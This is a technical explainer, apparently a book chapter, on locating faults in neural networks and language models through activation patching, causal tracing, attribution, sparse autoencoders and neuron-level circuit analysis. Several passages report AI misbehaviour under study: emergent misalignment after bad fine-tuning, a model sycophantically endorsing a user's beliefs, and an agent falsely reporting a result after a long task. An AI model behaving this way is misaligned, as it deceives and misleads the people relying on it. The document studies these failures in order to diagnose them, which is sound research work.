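A language model can also read a training program and suggest what is wrong with it. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the code of 22 faulty programs, 13 with planted faults and 9 with real ones. The prompt named the task and dataset if they were well known and mentioned the general kinds of fault to look for, but included no worked examples. The researchers ran the prompt ten times for each program.

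GPT-4 had a recall of 0.84 when measured against the recorded repairs, while DeepFD, the best of the four conventional tools, reached 0.31. These figures rose to 0.91 and 0.61 when alternative repairs were accepted. GPT-4 found the planted fault in every attempt, taking about 15 seconds per attempt without training anything.

GPT-4 achieved this partly by making many suggestions. A typical reply listed six or seven possible problems, about four of which matched one of the study's 16 fault types. Naming four types at random would give a recall of about a quarter, so GPT-4 did far better than guessing. But its precision was 0.39, or 0.46 with alternatives, so most of the faults it named were not there. It did worse on the real faults, with a recall of 0.62. In one real program, the only fault was a wrong learning rate, and GPT-4 identified it in one attempt out of ten.

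The real programs came from Stack Overflow, so GPT-4 may have seen them and their answers during training. That cannot explain its perfect recall on the planted faults, which were new. GPT-4 more likely found those faults because the programs performed standard tasks, such as recognising digits, for which the usual settings are widely published online, so unusual ones are easy to spot. It might do worse on a network for an unfamiliar task, where nobody has published good settings.

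A second experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues asked three GPT models to choose settings for 30 faulty programs, without telling them which settings were faulty. The models' choices significantly improved 28 programs, while random search, with a time limit equal to 20 training runs, improved 17. Eight of the programs were versions of one network, which estimated where a person was looking from an image of an eye, each with a different planted fault. GPT-4's settings produced the same average error, 0.032, in all eight cases, which was lower than the fault-free original's 0.046. In an earlier trial, including the faulty settings in the prompt hardly changed the results. GPT-4 had in effect supplied settings that suited the task whatever the fault was, which can be a very useful repair but does not locate the fault.

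GPT-4 dates from 2023. Current models are much better at reading and running code, and they can do more than read it once. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a system that coding agents operate in production at Amazon to check the training of large language models. The system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks that compare one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to catch 29 of the silent problems.

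A comparison like this can reveal a fault even when the loss is falling steadily, whereas DeepLocalize depends on something looking abnormal. It also doesn't need to identify which learned weight is responsible, so it can work on models far larger than those in the earlier studies. However, it requires an existing, trusted version of the part being checked. *Plumbline* reports that many of the problems were in the new parts of each model, for which a trusted version is presumably hardest to find.

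## Tracing a failure through the inside of a language model

Deepmufl found faulty layers by altering a small network one piece at a time and recording which answers changed. Researchers trace failures through language models in a similar way. They alter whole layers, attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), or single neurons. They usually change activations rather than weights, so each alteration lasts for a single run of the model.

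### Switching a part off

The simplest alteration is ablation, which switches off a part of the model by setting its activation to zero. If the model then stops making a mistake, that part contributed to it.

Zero may be an abnormal value for a neuron, though. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text. Setting it to zero removes the information the neuron carried about the input, but it also gives later layers a value they never received in training, which alone may change the output. Researchers therefore often substitute the neuron's average activation (5 in this example) or its activation on some other text.

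Ablation also cannot separate the parts that cause a particular failure from the parts the model needs for every answer. Removing an early layer will prevent a wrong answer, but it will also prevent most right answers.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching gets around this by comparing two inputs that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

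1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one part's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied part carries the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Parts that handle the grammar, or the fact that a place name should come next, behave the same way in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. To debug a failure, an engineer pairs an input on which the model fails with a nearly identical one on which it succeeds.

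*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the result depends on the direction of copying. Copying a part's activations from the successful run into the failing one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying them the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one in the failing run repairs the output, but spoiling one in the successful run has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does not repair the output, but spoiling one breaks it.

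Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities). They found that probability can miss parts that push the model away from the right answer, which are the parts a debugger is looking for. If such a part lowers the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, the change looks negligible, but the logit difference falls by about 2.3.

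### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a variant called causal tracing, which needs no second sentence. The researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of the sentence, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The researcher then restores the original activations one place at a time:

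tracing effect = P(answer, subject noised, one place restored) − P(answer, subject noised)

Dividing this by the total loss that the noise caused gives a fraction between 0, for no effect, and 1, for full recovery. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. Suppose that restoring one group of layers raises it to 0.60 (an invented figure):

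(0.60 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.65

Those layers therefore recover 65% of what the noise destroyed. The percentages for different places can add up to more than 100%, because the same information passes through several of them in turn.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring layers of ordinary neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered up to 1.6. The group concluded that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, though Hase and colleagues later found that the tracing effect hardly predicts which layer is best to edit.

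### Estimating the effect of every part at once

Patching takes a separate run for every part tested. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. At a hundred runs a second, testing them all would take more than ten months. Even a coarse search can be slow. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024), restoring only the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours for 50 examples.

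Attribution replaces all these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × slope

The slope is how fast the output measure changes as the activation changes. It comes from the same calculus as training, and one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every part. Adding the two ordinary runs that supply the old and new activations brings the total to three passes instead of billions.

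This is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the output changes along a straight line. Suppose it really follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the activation:

| Old x | New x | Slope at old x | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.0025 | −0.02 | −0.88 |

The first estimate is good because the curve is nearly straight between 0 and −1. The second is wrong by a factor of more than 40 because the curve is almost flat (saturated) at 6, and its slope there does not reflect the steep drop further along. Attention layers contain curves like this, and Kramár and colleagues found that many of the parts attribution missed were inputs to them. Attribution can also miss a part that affects the output along two routes with opposite signs, because the estimates for the two routes may cancel almost exactly even when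 the true effects do not.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one remedy for saturation, which is to average the slope over several points between the old and new values. Using eight evenly spaced points changes the second estimate to −0.88 but takes roughly eight times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues instead recommend ranking the parts by attribution and checking the highest-ranked ones by patching. This check removes false positives but doesn't catch parts that attribution ranked too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining parts to estimate how much they might have missed.

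Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 model-task pairs. For the five model parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. The GPT-2 attention head that was actually seventh most important for this task ranked 27th by attribution patching.

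Zhang and Wang add a second term to the estimate, equal to half the curvature times the square of the change. This moved that head up to 12th. In the saturated example above, the extra term would improve the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, so for large changes they divide the change into small steps and correct each one. On the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the error from 20% to 4%. The error fell much less on factual recall, where it was still between 32% and 64% after correction.

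Attribution can also be a poor approximation of patching in a model built for one kind of job. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution and real patching (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Before relying on attribution, an engineer should compare it with patching on a sample of parts from the same model.

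### OpenAI's search for the cause of misaligned answers

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applied attribution to two failures in language models at OpenAI. In the first, a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

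The search covered latents, which are directions in the model's activations that a sparse autoencoder had found and that often match a recognisable concept. The autoencoder had about two million of them. OpenAI's earlier method compared a model with a version from before the bad fine-tuning and picked out the latents whose activations had changed most. This method needed both versions, and a latent can change a great deal without causing the failure.

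The new method needs only the faulty model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected prompts to which the model sometimes replied well and sometimes badly, and sampled replies until they had pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. There were 35 pairs for the first failure and 148 for the second. For each latent at each token of the prompt, they calculated

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

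Here a is the model's activation at a middle layer, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, which falls as the reply becomes more probable. The first factor measures how much raising the latent helps the reply, and the second measures how far the latent is above its average. If g · d is −0.2 and the latent is 3 above its average, the attribution is 0.6. Returning the latent to its average should then raise the loss by about 0.6, which would multiply the reply's probability by e⁻⁰·⁶, or about 0.55.

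They subtracted each latent's attribution for the good reply from its attribution for the bad one, then averaged the differences over tokens and pairs. Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. Latents that help any fluent reply to that prompt therefore largely cancel out.

For each failure, the researchers took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and compared them with the 100 whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a separate well-behaved one. They tested both sets by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could suppress the failure in the faulty model or produce it in the well-behaved one, and their average effect was larger.

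Steering with the same latent produced the largest increase in both sets, 53% for misaligned answers and 40% for undesirable validation. The words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it made the model's answers aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent.

Two failures that look unrelated to a user may share an internal cause, so an engineer who repairs one should check the other. The steering results are weaker evidence about the original bad answers, because a strong push towards incendiary language could make almost any model look misaligned. A more direct test would be to suppress this one latent in the faulty models and count how many of the original failures disappear. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the method also has the weakness of the straight-line estimate. Steering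 can check only the latents that attribution has already selected.

### Following the steps between question and answer

An engineer with a list of important latents still needs to know how they work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew such connections as attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They first trained a second network to imitate the model's layers of ordinary neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Like latents, these features often match a recognisable concept. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, then removed the weak connections. They grouped features with similar meanings by hand and tested the resulting account by suppressing or activating those groups in the original model.

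One of the diagnosed failures was a false citation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

The graphs showed that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the same "known answer" features, although the model lacked the answer. This suppressed the refusal, and the model produced a plausible title. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the model eventually declined to answer. Activating them for Batson made it invent a paper.

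This diagnosis is more useful than a location alone because it predicts that the model will also fail on other obscure questions about familiar names. But the diagnosis is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't show why the model drew on one part of a prompt and ignored another.

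Attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. An engineer debugging a particular failure cannot choose an easier prompt, so the success rate may be lower.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a second network takes a lot of compute, and the result never reproduces the original exactly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this because their neuron circuits were too large. It is still unclear whether neurons or learned features are the better unit.

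Arora and colleagues made two changes that produced much smaller circuits. Earlier comparisons had used each layer's output, in which the weights have already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead cut the circuits' size by a factor of about 100. They also used a form of attribution that treats nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers, so it needs only one backward pass.

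One test of the method used subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The preference stayed nearly the same when every other neuron was set to its average activation, and nearly vanished when only those 200 were. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

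They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Lindsey and colleagues had also studied. Tracing found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

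Steering one of the six groups, "state", did not change the top answer, and the researchers had excluded 12 neurons by hand before they began. These are also circuits for things the model does correctly. The method reduces the work of looking for a fault because it works on any version of the model without further training, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

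### Parts that compensate for a missing one

All these methods can underestimate a part's importance if other parts make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect across several models and found it in many heads in the later layers, though the repair was partial.

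Judging a component's importance by removing it can be misleading, as the name task in GPT-2 shows. Three heads help write the right name, but Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of "Mary" from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

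Testing heads in combination would reveal the backups, but GPT-2's smallest version has 144 heads and so 487,344 possible groups of three. Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads already known to matter and score each other head as follows:

score = (effect of removing it when the known heads are missing) − (effect of removing it when they are present)

A backup scores high because it matters only after the known heads are removed. The score ranks a random one of the eight backups above a random other head 94% of the time, while the best method that examines only the intact model reaches 67%. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the model is disturbed.

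Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the answer, and varied the signal in those neurons gradually. At a dose of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is reversed. Another part's contribution to the right answer then followed a straight line:

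contribution = own + γ × dose

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal model the part contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. When the main signal disappears, the part contributes +1. It appears to compensate for the loss, but the same rule produces both values.

Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten testable heads also followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes. Compensation therefore seems, at least in these cases, to be a constant opposing effect that becomes visible when the part it opposes is removed. Whichever account is right, a small ablation effect does not show that a part is unimportant.

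### Dependence on the comparison input

Patching explains a difference between two runs, so the result depends on the choice of second run. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one landmark for another instead of adding random noise, as causal tracing does, the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared. Peaks were two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise produces activations unlike any the model normally computes, and they recommend swapping words instead.

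The search for a circuit can fail if the comparison text is badly matched. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for the circuit behind sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in multiple-choice questions. The method found nothing usable when the comparison was ordinary web text, because the two sets of text differed in much more than sycophancy. Ordinary text did work as the comparison for toxic language. The resulting circuit shared only 7% of its connections with the original one, but steering with it had a similar effect.

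Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once, including the comparison input, the kind of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations applied to GPT-2's name task, 7,561 produced a circuit. A typical pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuits most often placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers (41%), and next most often in the late layers (28%).

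*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring explanation for such differences. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common or rare words as input. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared gave at least 99% of the performance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the protein model ESM-3, where changing the comparison input affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

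Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreement in GPT-2 and found that the circuits hardly agreed in function either. The studies' results probably differ because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. An engineer can reduce the problem by using one method, repeating the search with several well-matched comparisons, and keeping only the parts that appear in most of the results. Some variation will remain, because *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a part's importance changes from one input to the next even under exact patching. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a model may also use different circuits for different wordings of the same task.

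### Failures that take thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. That was enough for the false citation, because whether the model would answer was in effect settled by the time it wrote its first word. An agent that generates 5,000 tokens on a programming task and then reports a false result has made 5,000 such choices. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) deals with long reasoning by tracing only selected tokens, which requires a way to identify the ones that matter.

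An error may also reach the final answer through text the model wrote earlier. Suppose an agent misreads a file, writes down the wrong number, and uses it 3,000 tokens later. Tracing the final answer leads back to the written number, which the model copied correctly, so the engineer must then start a second trace to find out why the model wrote that number. Patching is also awkward, because changing an early activation can change the next word and then everything after it, and the two runs soon have no matching tokens to compare.

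Newer methods repeat the trace automatically. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes several that follow influence through intermediate tokens, including one that scores a whole stretch of output at once and then traces back from the earlier words that influenced it. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations, turn by turn. In its refund example, the trace goes from the last turn back to the assistant's previous turn, then to a tool's result, the call that produced it, and finally the customer's request.

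These methods locate the text that influenced an answer, but an engineer still needs patching or attribution to find the part of the network that misused it. Errors also accumulate with each step of a trace. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, a four-step trace has a 66% chance of being entirely right, and a twenty-step trace has only a 12% chance.

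## Whether the located parts mean what they seem to mean

After correctly tracing a fault to a single neuron, an engineer still has to work out what the neuron does in order to decide how to repair it and predict what else the repair might affect. Researchers usually collect the texts or images that activate the neuron most strongly and look for a common feature, but often there seems to be none. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

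Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. If such a neuron made the network mistake a cat for a car, switching it off might correct that mistake but also make the network worse at recognising cars. Early attempts to describe the neurons of language models suggested that few had a simple meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

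### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for the observed polysemanticity has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activation across several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

Two neurons can represent five concepts as arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart around a circle, with one neuron's activation as the horizontal coordinate and the other's as the vertical. A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each coordinate of the current activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adding the two products. If only concept 1 is present, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5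 picks out concept 1. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add together. Each then scores only 0.19 (1 − 0.81), while concept 2, which lies between them, scores 0.62 (0.31 + 0.31). The later layer would detect concept 2, which is absent, and miss concepts 1 and 3.

Superposition therefore works only if the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since each of the two neurons here helps represent several concepts. Large networks have room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, so any two concepts interfere less.

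If this account is right, an engineer should look for the arrows instead of the neurons. The sparse autoencoders described earlier do this, using only a few latents for each activation:

rebuilt activation = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

training loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Each d is the direction of one latent, and each f is its strength, which is zero or positive. The second term of the loss penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For the two neurons above, a successful autoencoder would find five latents.

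The autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals at one layer. The model usually became only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Many papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes more computing than the last. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to convert the rise in loss into computing accurately. Newer autoencoders may do better. Still, if a fault lies in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, searching its latents will not find it.

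The latents can also differ between training runs. One run might learn a single latent for cars, while another learns one for red cars and one for all other cars, and both may rebuild the activations about equally well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, attribute this kind of instability to data that do not determine a unique answer. An engineer may therefore blame a fault on a latent that a second autoencoder would not contain.

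### The case that neurons were readable all along

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argues that researchers abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view that the essay disputes. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

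*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, when the network mistakes a cat for a car, the neuron would have correctly detected a V, and the fault would lie in whichever later part should have told the cat's V from the car's.

Cammarata blames the rest of Inception v1's confusing neurons on its architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design that left the network's size and training data unchanged.

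For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The smaller functions seem to appear as a neuron develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its functions were unrelated. Under superposition their grouping would be arbitrary, but this neuron's development during training explains it.

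Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on several choices. Including weaker activations brings in more loosely related material. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also reported unrelated functions for this neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only earlier words.

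Counting poles separately also makes the result look cleaner than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. Switching that neuron off removes both functions, so suppressing only the sign that contributed to the failure is safer.

### Testing the descriptions

A plausible description of a neuron may still be wrong, so Goodfire tested whether descriptions could predict what neurons do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

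When researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, choosing them afresh on each run of the model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in its top or bottom 3%, so examples where it activates strongly are a better guide to its function than examples where it activates weakly.

They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had few modes.

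Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers checked the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
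- A model used them to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because random text is an easy comparison. A passage about Denver differs from a random passage in many ways, so a judge could tell them apart using a description that was only roughly right. The 73% is better evidence for debugging, because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

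### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Goodfire's audit and most earlier work start from the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, start from its output. Each neuron has a fixed list of output weights, w, and adds the following to the residual stream:

contribution = activation × w

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate a contribution into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a way to read the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It relies on slopes averaged over many positions in text.

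One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description based on when the neuron activates did not mention John.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, so it does not confirm it. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never adds both at once, so it would not count towards the 1%. But the result suggests that an engineer who examines one failure can usually find a single meaning for what a neuron did there.

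Facts are still hard to assign to one place. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an engineer can make sense of a list of them, but no single neuron holds the fact. Arora and colleagues' circuit for state capitals was similar, with separate groups of neurons for "Texas" and "say a capital".

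### Objections

Several researchers think the claims go too far. Nanda objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes.

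Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises against relying on the exact percentage. Goodfire's companion study answers part of Potts's criticism with measurements. Hilton's point holds even if every neuron is readable, because a model uses so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Goodfire's first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Attribution can narrow these down to the neurons that matter for a particular failure, though it is subject to the errors already described.

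inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out part of the model. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but did not touch a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

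The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers most need explanations for behaviour that nobody expected, and proposes testing the descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The objection is serious for debugging because failures often occur on unusual inputs, and a description based on ordinary text may omit the function that caused the failure.

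Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the layers of ordinary neurons, where the interference would create too much noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, an engineer can read neurons directly but still needs an autoencoder or a similar tool to interpret the residual stream.

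### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

All these studies judge an explanation partly by whether it makes sense to a person. Méloux and colleagues show why this is risky. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

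Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. When they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, several components of its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance. Although the network had learned nothing about films or feelings, random weights still turn different words into different numbers. A sentence containing "awful" therefore remains distinguishable from one containing "superb", and the probe itself can learn the difference.

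Researchers have found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently meaningful latents from untrained transformers, and that circuit searches can find explanations in random networks. Méloux and colleagues think both results arise because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. If either of two routes through a network is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing only one of them passes the usual tests, whichever route it contains. Patching can correctly measure how much a part affects the output without showing that the mechanism is located only there.

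The simplest control they recommend is to apply the method to the same network with random weights. If a method gave clear descriptions for 90% of a trained model's neurons and 60% of a random copy's (invented figures), most of those descriptions would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. In their own test on probes, this control removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of other effects. They still call it "a very low bar". They also want researchers to compare an explanation with plausible rivals, report how uncertain it is, and check that it predicts the effects of new inputs and interventions.

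The 2026 studies meet the last of these demands fairly well. Tigges and colleagues predicted activations and repaired damage, while Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. On uncertainty, Cammarata lists the choices that would change the 90% figure, which is useful but not a margin of error.

Neither Goodfire's nor Anthropic's summary of its findings reports a comparison with an untrained network. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in the trained model, which tests whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures, but not whether the method would also find convincing descriptions in an untrained network. The missing comparison matters most for the 95% accuracy, because a neuron in an untrained network might respond mainly to a few particular words, and a description that listed them could predict its responses well.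 It matters less for the 73%, because an untrained network's predictions are already no better than chance, so switching off a neuron does no consistent damage for a description to repair.

### Naming the culprit

Suppose a model answers "John" when asked who wrote the third Gospel, traditionally attributed to Luke, and attribution points to the layer-28 neuron. An engineer who believes in superposition would look for a latent that is active in this failure, preferably one that a second autoencoder also finds, rather than blame the neuron itself. An engineer who follows Cammarata would examine the neuron's strongest activations on the relevant side of zero, but might produce a description that never mentions John. Shone and Dunlap's method gives the more useful label, "adds John". Their results on facts also suggest that switching off this one neuron may not correct the answer, so the engineer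 should expect to identify a group of neurons.

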